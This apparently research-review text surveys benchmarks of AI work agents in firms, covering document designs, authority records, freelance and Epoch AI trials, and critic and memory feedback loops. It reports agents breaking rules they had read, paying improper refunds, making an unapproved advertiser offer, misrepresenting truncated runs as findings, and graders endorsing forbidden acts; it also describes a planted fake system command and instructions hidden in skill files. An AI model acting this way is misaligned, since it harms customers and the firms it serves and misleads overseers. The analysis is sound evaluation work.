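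This makes 668 tickets. Seven builders did the Redwood and Knowledge Perturbations parts, and six of them built all six designs for the airline, so the total number of conversations is

7 × 290 + 36 × 311 + 7 × 5 × 67 = 15,571.

A program checks the records after each conversation, and the agent passes only if every required change was made and nothing forbidden happened. Many tickets come in pairs with the same opening message but different correct outcomes, so an agent that always gives a standard answer fails at least one ticket in each pair. Every support agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between them come from what the builders made.

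The lead author, Rishikesh Devanathan, works at Observe.AI, which sells AI software for customer service centres. Such a firm benefits if companies believe that building and maintaining a support agent takes expertise. The researchers have published the tickets, the agents and the conversations, so others can check the results.

### Six ways to store the airline's rules

The airline's support agents could process at most 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each call to the model, so no builder could paste in the whole collection. The table gives the share of tickets passed after the updates, grouped by whether the rules behind the ticket were new, unchanged or changed.

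| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Wiki, read with file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Prompts and step-by-step workflows, without search | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Original documents, read with file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Wiki, searched through an index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents, searched through an index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

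Overall, the knowledge graph, the prompts and the wiki with file commands scored within one point of each other. The original documents with an index scored 13 points lower. On the same material, file commands scored 9 to 10 points higher than an index. An index returns isolated passages, whereas an agent with file commands can look at a page's headings and see whether it is marked as a draft before relying on it.

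Agents that used the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones, because the old version remained alongside the new one. The other designs did only 3 to 6 points worse. Using a wiki cost less than half as much per ticket as using the original documents, so the savings covered the extra cost of compiling it after about 80 tickets. Building the airline's agents with GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a fifth as much as with Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-6.1 Sol linked to the original files, whereas Opus 5.5 condensed them. The agents built by GPT-6.1 Sol cost more than twice as much to run, and their total cost was higher.

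Some updates went wrong in ways a manager would find hard to see. At Redwood, Claude Sonnet 5.5 once used file dates to look for changes, missed the pages that had just arrived, and produced an agent that did much worse. At a later stage the researchers limited the size of each prompt, but two other builders tested their updated agents without the limit, and those agents then failed on real tickets. Each combination of builder and design ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. However, the advantage of file commands appeared with both the wiki and the original documents.

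More elaborate architectures remain proposals. Avini and Trez (2026), in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, would combine a knowledge graph with simulations of a firm's departments and with rules about what its software may do. They call this a position paper and leave validation to future work, although a Brazilian hospital already uses part of the design. Bakal proposes skills that link to one another and carry their own approval rules. In a survey at Yahoo, Bakal's employer, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week with such skills, but a survey of users can't show how they would have done without them. The airline results give little reason to expect much from a complex structure alone, since the knowledge graph did only about as well overall as a set of well-organised prompts.

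### Fragmented, incomplete, conflicting and noisy documents

In Knowledge Perturbations, the builders started afresh with each version of the documents while the tickets stayed the same. The customers were all cooperative.

| Version | What the researchers did to the documents | Change in success compared with complete documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | Split the rules across several pages | Far smaller than with incomplete documents |
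| Incomplete | Deleted deciding clauses from two rules | Median loss of 15 points |
| Conflicting | Added drafts and archived pages that contradict the rules | No loss |
| Noisy | Added dozens of unrelated company documents | No loss |

In the incomplete version, where some facts were not recorded anywhere, the agents mostly guessed. One deleted clause named the team that handles exports of audit logs. Without it, the agent should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person. The agents of six of the seven builders failed all of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note and assured the customers that this was the right place. Unrecorded information was therefore a cause of failure, but a more cautious agent would have avoided the damage.

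The 15-point loss depends on how many tickets happened to involve the two damaged rules, so it is not a general estimate. The good results with conflicting and noisy documents probably also overstate how well the agents handle such material. The outdated pages carried dates or labels, and with at most 60 documents, the builders could read everything and discard what was irrelevant. Keeping irrelevant pages raised running costs. GPT-6.1 Sol put 43 of the noisy pages into every prompt, and its agent cost four times as much per ticket as Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

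Outdated versions of rules did more harm at the airline. When the support agent had every rule it needed, it succeeded on about 70% of tickets, but on only about a third when it also had six or more outdated versions. Those tickets may have been harder in other ways, since the researchers did not assign the outdated versions at random.

### Failures despite having the rule

In all three parts of the benchmark, most failed checks occurred when the rule was already in the support agent's files. At Redwood, agents often guessed a value or closed a ticket early when they should have asked the customer a question. At the airline, failures were split almost evenly among cases where the agent lacked the rule, cases where it never got the facts from the customer, and cases where it had both but took the wrong action. When a customer gave a wrong booking number or date and corrected it in the next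 message, the agent had often already issued the payment. Agents succeeded with 66% of straightforward customers, but less than half as often with customers who corrected themselves.

This appears to contradict *WorkWorlds*, where differences in finding the evidence were large enough to explain the whole gap between selected files and full access. Part of the conflict arises because *WorkWorlds* counted evidence as found only if the agent had read it, whereas Context2Agent Bench counts a rule as held if its wording is anywhere in the agent's files. An agent that searched ten thousand documents and never opened the right one would still count as having the rule. When the rule was available, agents with ready-made prompts made errors of their own on about one ticket in four, and agents searching the original documents on about four in ten. Some of that difference probably comes from the same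 difficulty in finding evidence that *WorkWorlds* measured.

The two results also concern different questions, because what explains the gap between two conditions may not explain every failure. The agents in *WorkWorlds* still failed about one criterion in six after reading the evidence. But when all the files were available, they had not reached the evidence in 175 of their 275 failures, so finding it was the larger problem there.

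Task design probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. A task in *WorkWorlds* ends with a written document, and the agent has nobody to question. A support agent must also find out what the customer has left out, resist requests for exceptions and take actions it may be unable to reverse, so it has more opportunities to fail after finding the rule. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same rules and cases twice, once with a customer to question and once with all the customer's facts written down.

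Other benchmarks confirm that agents break rules they have read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found that the text of the rule had reached the agent in 99.1% of 1,016 violations. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. Its usual justification was the user's goal. Reading a rule could still make a difference, because if nearly every agent reads the rule, nearly every violation will follow a reading. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, they read the guide to consent in 76% of runs but often still took actions such as scheduling care without the patient's permission.

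Long documents make this harder. *HANDBOOK.md* gives agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and the best of 30 model configurations met every requirement in only 36.2% of attempts. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leading scores, so these agents often did most of the job, but the requirement they missed could be an approval.

### Supplying the facts about authority

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, asked agents to decide which version of a piece of software should be in use. In one task, the current version hides login details in a log but leaves cookies visible, and a newer version hides both. If an outside system has accepted the newer version for publication, the agent should adopt it. If the system has rejected it, the agent should change nothing. Only the record of acceptance or rejection differs between the two cases.

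Suppose an agent without that record has to choose, and adopts the newer version with probability p. It cannot tell the cases apart, so p is the same in both. It is right with probability p when the system accepted the version and 1 − p when the system rejected it, and its average over the two is

(p + (1 − p))/2 = 1/2.

A better model would still be right only half the time.

The researchers created 32 such cases, using two small models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. The agents resolved all 32 when they had the record, whether as raw receipts or in a structured form, and none without it. The score of zero overstates how badly they acted without the record, because they were allowed to stop without deciding, and stopping did not count as a success even when it left the correct version in place. None of them adopted a version without authority. The experiment therefore shows that agents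 can use a fact about authority when they get one, in tasks built so that this fact decides the answer. These agents were also more careful than the ones that misdirected the audit log requests, perhaps because they had no retired note containing a plausible answer.

A separate planning test, in which agents proposed whether to publish work in a shared workspace, had mixed results. Each model faced eight cases where publishing was not authorised.

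| Unsafe proposals out of 8 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without authority receipts | 5 | 7 |
| Raw receipts | 8 | 1 |
| The same facts in structured form | 0 | 6 |

Raw receipts made one model much safer and the other less safe, and the structured form reversed this. DeepSeek's zero is less impressive than it looks because the model gave no valid decision in seven of the eight cases. The exact numbers mean little with so few cases, but a firm can't assume that a format that works for one model will work for another.

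Li and colleagues then passed the proposals based on the structured form through a program that checked authority just before publication. The program blocked all six unsafe proposals and carried out all 12 valid, authorised ones. It could not carry out four other authorised cases because the model had not made a valid proposal for them.

### The security cost of wider access

An agent can repeat anything it reads to the wrong person, and agents in simulated offices had trouble keeping information confidential. One precaution is to show an agent only what its role requires. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), agents whose access was limited by role did as well on a company's service-outage policy as agents that could see every tool. This works when the firm knows in advance what each role needs. The experts in *WorkWorlds* sometimes misjudged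 this, so limiting access can again leave agents without information they need.

Wider access also exposes an agent to more text planted to mislead it. One ticket in *Context2Agent Bench* contained a fake system command to issue a $500 travel credit. No agent paid, including those in 27 runs whose builders had left out the airline's rule against such tricks. But when customers who were not entitled to money politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps or make an exception for family, about nine in ten agents paid, even with the rule in their files.

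The misleading text can also come from inside the company. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent whose instructions include a legal requirement to use certified suppliers for orders above $1,000. Agents' compliance with rules like this broke down when the surrounding text included a manager's exception, a board policy that put cost first, or news that another agent had escaped an audit. Each extra document may give an agent another excuse to break a rule. Telling agents to ignore everything except the handbook would cause other errors, because some messages have real authority. In one task in *HANDBOOK.md*, the author of a procedure changes it by email, and an agent that follows the old text gets the task wrong.

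Skills carry a further risk because they can include programs as well as instructions. *SkillsBench* counted about two million skills in public collections and other sources. Kevin and colleagues warn that a perfectly formatted, clearly written skill can still have an instruction planted in one of its reference files. A firm that copies a skill without scanning it may be letting a stranger direct an agent with access to its customer records.

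Most builders in Context2Agent Bench gave the support agent unrestricted refund and credit tools and let the model judge who was eligible. The few agents that refused improper payments mostly worked through a checklist of conditions first. In one of its Redwood agents, GPT-6.1 Sol built the check into the tool itself, so that it would disable a customer's access key only if the requester was listed as an administrator or security contact. A persuasive message cannot bypass such a check, but someone has to know the rule and program it before the request arrives.

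## Trials on real and paid work

When researchers invent a company for a trial, they also decide what counts as good work there. In two recent trials, agents instead attempted work that a real organisation or client had wanted done, and people judged the results as an employer or customer would. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, used projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients.

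### Work at Epoch AI

For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho had AI agents try tasks from his own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents failed every task, and describes a larger trial from October 2026. That trial had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that each of the six models received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

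Epoch graded the work with rubrics that listed the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the AI agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

At that score, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Meeting about two-thirds of the criteria doesn't necessarily mean the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A draft that meets 65% of the criteria may still save time, but someone has to check it to find out which criteria it misses.

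One of the graphic design tasks tested whether a model could pick up a house style. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts, but it produced one too cluttered with information to make its point. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple chart. Knowing what to leave out is close to tacit knowledge, which Ide and Talamàs expect AI to acquire from examples. Here the examples were not enough, although a single chart is weak evidence against their argument.

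GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Under such a limit, a model that could solve every problem would appear to solve only 78% of them, and readers would have no obvious reason to doubt the figure. Checking why a run ended without an answer is ordinary good practice in any laboratory, so knowing more about Epoch would probably not have prevented the mistake.

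Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so the 65% average excludes some of the work that models do best. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. That success rate can be enough for simple charts, since a person can look at one and ask for another if needed.

### A second round in November

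*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models again in November, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but that is evidently a lower standard than the one for employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings.

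The two newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top Epoch's Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, with roughly equal scores. Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead in the test at Epoch, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 11 points ahead in a single run of CoworkerBench. The two tests differ in many ways, but this reversal is what one would expect if competence depends on the job and the organisation as well as the model.

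The sample is too small to be sure of that. A difference between full marks and zero on just two of the 11 tasks would produce a gap of 18 points. Each task was attempted only once, so some of the difference could also be luck.

If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's newer model gained 17 points without any extra knowledge of Epoch, which fits the general-capability explanation. OpenAI's newer model scored no higher than its predecessor, although it does better on the general index. A manager therefore can't assume that an upgrade will improve the work in a particular office without retesting it there.

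### Freelance projects with a complete brief

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, music and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers examples of their past work. The freelancers reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median cost of $200, though a few projects had taken over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

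Each project has a written brief, input files and the finished work of a professional, who also supplied the brief and files. The researchers checked that the brief and files were sufficient, and excluded work that required a team or contact with the client. Scale AI explains that freelance projects were attractive because they are self-contained. In Barres and colleagues' terms, many of the projects have high technical difficulty, but the selection removed nearly all the organisational difficulty.

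The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators judged whether "a reasonable client" would accept each result as the commissioned work, and the majority decided. The evaluators forgave minor flaws in the agent's work if the professional's had similar ones. The researchers had first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. A 65% score at Epoch and a 2.5% automation rate are not directly comparable, because Epoch's rubrics can give credit for part of a job, while the automation rate counts only finished jobs.

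The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. A better reason to trust the first results is that the researchers rechecked every pass. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen results for wrongly rejected work and found none, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

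### From 2.5% to 16%

In October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, with an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus led second place by only one of the 240 projects. The projects it completed were among the cheaper ones. The professionals' prices for them totalled $1,720, or 1.2% of a possible $143,991.

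Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. They also found inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Agents did well on some projects, mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

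In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported a success rate of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now give 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had 6.3%. All these models are older than the ones in Epoch's trial, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

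Some of the rise may come from better working conditions. In the first round, one of the set-ups stopped agents after an hour by default, and no agent spent more than $30 per project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a larger budget and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first set-up had held the models back. But they also report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software, so those two changes alone do not explain the later scores.

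The July results allow a cleaner comparison. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same software with the same briefs and files, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150, against $50 for Opus 4.8, but mainly because it costs more to run. The stronger model therefore seems to have done much better with the same information, as the general-capability explanation predicts.

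Even so, Fable 5 failed more than four projects in five. In one failed project, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work and found the problem much later.

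Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the original failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. Neither missing information nor poor judgement about authority can explain most of the failures, because the agents had the relevant files and did not need anyone's approval.

### Professional tasks with too many files

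APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, also supplies the information each task needs, but mixes it with files the task doesn't need. Its 480 tasks imitate the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The task's folder contains the facts of the breach and material on that law, but also files about another client and about privacy laws elsewhere. Experts invented the tasks, so nobody had commissioned the work.

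Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks with GDPval, the test built from professional assignments:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts and refined to be hard for models |
| Information supplied | Only what is necessary | Only what is necessary | Much more than is necessary |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio and 3D models | Office documents | Short text answers |
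| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | People compare it with a professional's work | A language model applies a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Agents did much better on APEX-Agents than on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both, with 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. If finding the right information were the main obstacle, agents should have done worse on APEX-Agents, so their difficulty with the freelance work must have come mostly from something other than searching for files.

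The comparison with GDPval suggests that grading is not the main reason, though it may contribute, since grading by a language model that checks facts against a list may be more lenient than grading by a person who judges a finished design. GDPval also has people compare the agent's output with a professional's, and it also supplies only the necessary information. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval's tasks but on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. It used less reasoning effort on the freelance projects, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

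When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long the professional had taken, the agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This makes project length a less likely cause of the failures, because agents should fail more often on longer jobs if every extra step brings another chance of failure. Hours of human work are a poor measure of difficulty for an agent, which can finish some digital art in minutes but can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician would write down quickly.

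That leaves the kind of output as the most plausible explanation. Models are weaker with images, sound and 3D software than with text, and Brand and Burnham add that agents had to use substitutes for some of the standard design programs. "General capability" is a slightly misleading name for what the agents lacked, because the same model may write an acceptable report and then fail to draw a floor plan from measurements in the same client's folder. An agent's reliability with a firm's contracts therefore doesn't show that it can do design work unsupervised.

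Comparing APEX-Agents with GDPval suggests the opposite, since agents scored 44 points lower on APEX-Agents, where they had to search through a messy folder. That fits the results of *WorkWorlds*, in which extra files made the evidence harder to find. But the APEX-Agents tasks were also refined to be difficult for models, and the two benchmarks are graded differently, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to irrelevant files.

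Scores on APEX-Agents have risen quickly. In late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. Mercor has issued version 1.1 of the tasks since the first release, so some of the rise from 30% may reflect changes to the test. Brand and Burnham had also suspected that the original software, with its 79 tools, was limiting the models' performance. As with CoworkerBench, Mercor profits from demand for such tests. If most of the improvement is real, newer models have become much better at finding and using information in an unfamiliar folder without anyone explaining the client's business to them.

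### Separating ability from context

None of these trials varies how much an agent knows about the organisation while keeping the task the same, the way *WorkWorlds* did with its files. The cluttered chart that Fable 5.1 drew therefore does not show whether the model lacked skill in design or lacked something that Epoch's designers know and the examples did not convey.

The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the designer already worked at Epoch and the model had only a newcomer's information. The designer's advantage therefore combines ability with experience of the organisation. A skilled outside designer working from the same examples would have been a better comparison. If the outsider's chart had also failed, the model's failure would probably have been due to missing local knowledge, whereas a pass would have meant that the model probably lacked ability.

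The freelancers may have had a similar advantage, because they could have discussed the work with the client, while the agents in the first round were told not to ask questions. A freelancer who writes the brief after finishing the job may also leave out preferences that had become obvious by then. The acceptance rule reduces this problem because evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. However, none of the agents' work went to the clients who had ordered the projects, and they might have been stricter or more lenient than the evaluators.

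Even a high automation rate would therefore not show that an agent could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such benchmarks to mean that professionals delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking. The score also doesn't estimate the share of freelance work that agents can do, since Mazeika and colleagues left out most legal work for privacy reasons, and content writing because AI could already do much of it. Outsiders can't inspect 230 of the 240 projects, which the researchers keep private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* entry in its benchmark catalogue "Not enough info".

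These trials barely test whether agents stay within their authority. An agent designing a ring has no opportunity to promise the customer a discount, and Epoch's graders assessed the quality of the work, not whether the agent had permission to publish it. Epoch could learn more about the causes of failure by giving each model the same task under three conditions: with only the request, with the materials a new employee would get, and with notes from the colleague who usually does the work. A skilled outsider would attempt the task under the same conditions, and the graders would not know who had produced which version. If the colleague's notes helped the outsider but not the model, the model would be failing to use local knowledge rather than lacking it.

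## Studies of feedback loops

In Epoch AI's trial, each model had one attempt at each task, and nobody told it what was wrong with the result. A new employee who draws a cluttered chart is usually told so and draws a better one. An agent can do the same if it has a feedback loop, meaning that the result of its work, or a judgement of it, returns to the agent and changes what it does next. The feedback can come from the software the agent is using, another model, a person during the task, or a record of corrections to earlier tasks.

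### Four kinds of loop

Suppose an agent that enters suppliers' invoices into a firm's payment system submits one without a cost code. The system rejects the form with an error message, and the agent looks up the code and submits the form again. The feedback arrives within seconds, and the mistake does no harm because the invoice never entered the system. Coding agents get the same kind of feedback from a failed test. However, the payment system rejects only what somebody programmed it to reject. If the agent enters a valid code that belongs to the wrong department, the form goes through and the agent gets no feedback.

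A critic, a second model that reviews the first one's work, might detect the wrong department. It compares the entry with the invoice and the firm's records and flags possible errors, and the worker model revises the entry until the critic flags no more. A round can take minutes, and the firm avoids the harm if the review comes before the payment. But the critic's feedback is only a judgement, so the critic may approve a bad entry or flag a good one.

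A person can also correct the agent during the task. The head of the department might see an unfamiliar charge and explain that two departments agreed in a meeting to share the cost, which neither model could have read anywhere. Her answer may take minutes or days, and by then the money may have gone out. A message is harder to undo at that point than a ledger entry. In CoworkerBench, Barres and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra offered an advertiser a replacement slot without approval and tried to withdraw the offer later the same afternoon, after the advertiser had already received it.

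A stored correction is a written note, for example that this supplier's charges are shared, which the agent reads before it enters the next invoice. The note may prevent the agent from repeating its mistake on later invoices. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, points out that some corrections should apply more widely than others. Correcting a figure fixes one report, whereas repeated errors in reconciling accounts are a reason to add a check to every later report.

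### A critic for freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects. For its July 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety added a critic because worker agents tended to overrate their own output. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revised until the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center reports that this improved the results and that extra spending now led to better work.

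It gives no scores for the same models without a critic, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The best score rose from 4.2% to 15.8%, but the models, the software and the time limit changed as well. Comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 does not show the critic's effect, because both had one. A fair test would run one model twice on the same budget, once with a critic and once with the worker able to spend the money on revising its own drafts. Otherwise a critic could appear useful only because it makes the worker spend longer on the task.

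The feedback loop did not stop all the bad work. GPT-5.5's attractive picture of a bathroom still reached the human evaluators, even though the underlying 3D model was malformed. Either the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out first.

The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an automatic grader, an agent that opened both the AI's work and the professional's and judged whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, matching the human evaluators' rate. On two models it had not graded before, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Across a range of reasonable thresholds, the Center found that the grader overestimated the two models' acceptance rates by factors of roughly 3 and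 2.5, respectively.

Even if the grader accepted every project that people accepted, people would have rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted (1 − 6.25/17.9) and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects. However, the grader ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90). It could therefore help a firm choose between two models, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a particular design is ready for a client.

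The Center's explanation is that checking a design takes the same skill as making one. A grader has to open the 3D project and inspect its geometry to catch the bathroom picture, and operating such software is among the tasks agents do worst. The threshold was also based on older models' work. A firm that tunes a critic to its current agent should therefore expect to retest the critic after upgrading the agent.

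### Grading a workday without the rules

CoworkerBench tested graders on conduct, which requires no special software. Five of the models in the study each read the records of 446 simulated workdays three times and judged whether the agent had handled each day well. They saw everything the agent could see at the start of the day and everything it then did, but not the checks written for that day. The agents had passed 214 of the days and failed 232 under the benchmark's own grading, which used those checks.

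| Grader | Accepted, of the days the agent passed | Rejected, of the days the agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 38% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97% | 22% |

GPT-6.2 Astra caught the most failures but also rejected nearly a third of the good days. The other four accepted most of what they read, so their approval is weak evidence that a day was good. If an agent handled 68% of its days well, Gemini 4 Carbon, reviewing at the rates in the table, would accept 64.6 good days and 22.4 bad ones out of every hundred. Only 74% of the accepted days would be good, so the review would raise the firm's confidence in an accepted day by just six points.

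Barres and colleagues also examined what the graders wrote about the lapses when they accepted failed days, using only checks that every human quality reviewer had rated as fair. In 47% of cases the grader did not mention the lapse, in 14% it named the problem but accepted the day anyway, and in 39% it described the forbidden act and approved of it. A language model sorted the graders' reasons into these categories, and a second model's labels matched 86% of the time.

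The advertiser's replacement slot was one of these cases. The five graders each read the two failed days three times and approved the agent's work in all 30 readings. In 19 of them, the grader described the unapproved offer and endorsed it. Claude Fable 5.2 noted that the sales manager had not yet answered, but reasoned that "the slot is [the programming director's] to schedule".

The agent probably reasoned in much the same way when it made the offer. At most stations the programming director handles scheduling, so a model with general knowledge of television will assume that the director may propose a slot. Both the agent and the graders had the contract that required the sales manager's approval, but readers have no reason to check an assumption that seems obvious to them. A critic is useful because it makes different mistakes from the worker, and here the graders made the same mistake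 as the agent.

A critic catches fewer errors when it shares the assumptions that caused them. Suppose a worker makes ten errors. If the critic catches 70% of errors, whatever their cause, three remain on average. But if eight of the ten come from an assumption the critic shares, and it catches none of those and 70% of the other two, an average of 8.6 remain.

Using a different model as the critic may help a little. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.7 were each 24 to 33 percentage points worse at catching their own model's failures than the other graders' results would predict. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no clear effect. Hong similarly found in Epoch AI's November trial that models preferred their own output to better human work. But all five graders approved the advertiser's offer, so a different model will not necessarily interpret the organisation differently.

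A specific question seems to help much more. When GPT-6.2 Astra graded other workdays using the written checks, it agreed with the benchmark's grader on nearly every one. With those checks, it had to decide whether the sales manager had approved the slot in writing before the advertiser heard of it, which can be checked in the messages. But someone who knows the firm must write that question before the mistake happens, and it must reflect the firm's own rules, because the graders would have been right to approve at a station with looser ones.

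### Remembering a correction and following it

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents still follow a user's correction in later tasks. The researchers examined 32 long records of people working with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. They removed the user's preference from each request and varied how the agent could learn of it from earlier corrections. The results are averages over six models.

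| What the agent had besides the task | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Notes that a memory program, Mem0, retrieved for the task | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules only | 54.0% |
| All 29 stored rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a check on whether it had followed them | 70.1% |

Agents that were given all the relevant rules still ignored almost half of the preferences, so finding the right rule was only part of the problem. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then forgot it during a long task, while others treated it as less important than finishing the job. The setup in the last row, which added a check, scored 16 points higher than the same rules without one. However, its rules also stated more precisely when they applied, so the check may not account for the whole gain.

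Zhou and colleagues built this into a program that first determines whether a user's remark is a lasting correction, then which projects it covers and whether it replaces an older rule. Where possible, the program also writes a check and tests it on invented examples of compliance and violation before using it. In later tasks, the program can block an action or send a reply back for revision.

They tested the whole program with simulated users who corrected agents during some tasks and said nothing during later ones. On ClawArena, one of the two benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 100% of the applicable preferences without memory, 93% with Mem0 and 39% with the new program. On the other, which involves planning trips, the rates were 56%, 48% and 13%, but a rival memory program did nearly as well at 16%. The agents' scores on the tasks themselves hardly changed. Even with the new program, an agent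 can repeat some mistakes that a user has already corrected.

Deciding how long a correction should last is difficult. If a manager says to leave the logo off a report, she may mean this report or every report. Which one she means often depends on her reason, which she may not have explained. *MindMemOS* (2026), another memory system, leaves corrections that concern only the current task out of its permanent store. This is meant to keep useful corrections without turning temporary instructions into permanent rules.

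### The second day at work

Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, tested how well agents learn over two simulated workdays. The agent plays an intern with two to six tasks a day, such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting. At the end of the first day, it learns which steps it missed and writes down lessons. On the second day, it gets the same kinds of task in the same order, but with different names, files and figures. The score is the average share of steps the agent completes.

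| Model and tasks | Day 1 | Day 2, with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all tasks | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, easy tasks | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, hard tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all tasks | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, easy tasks | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard tasks | 0.21 | 0.24 |

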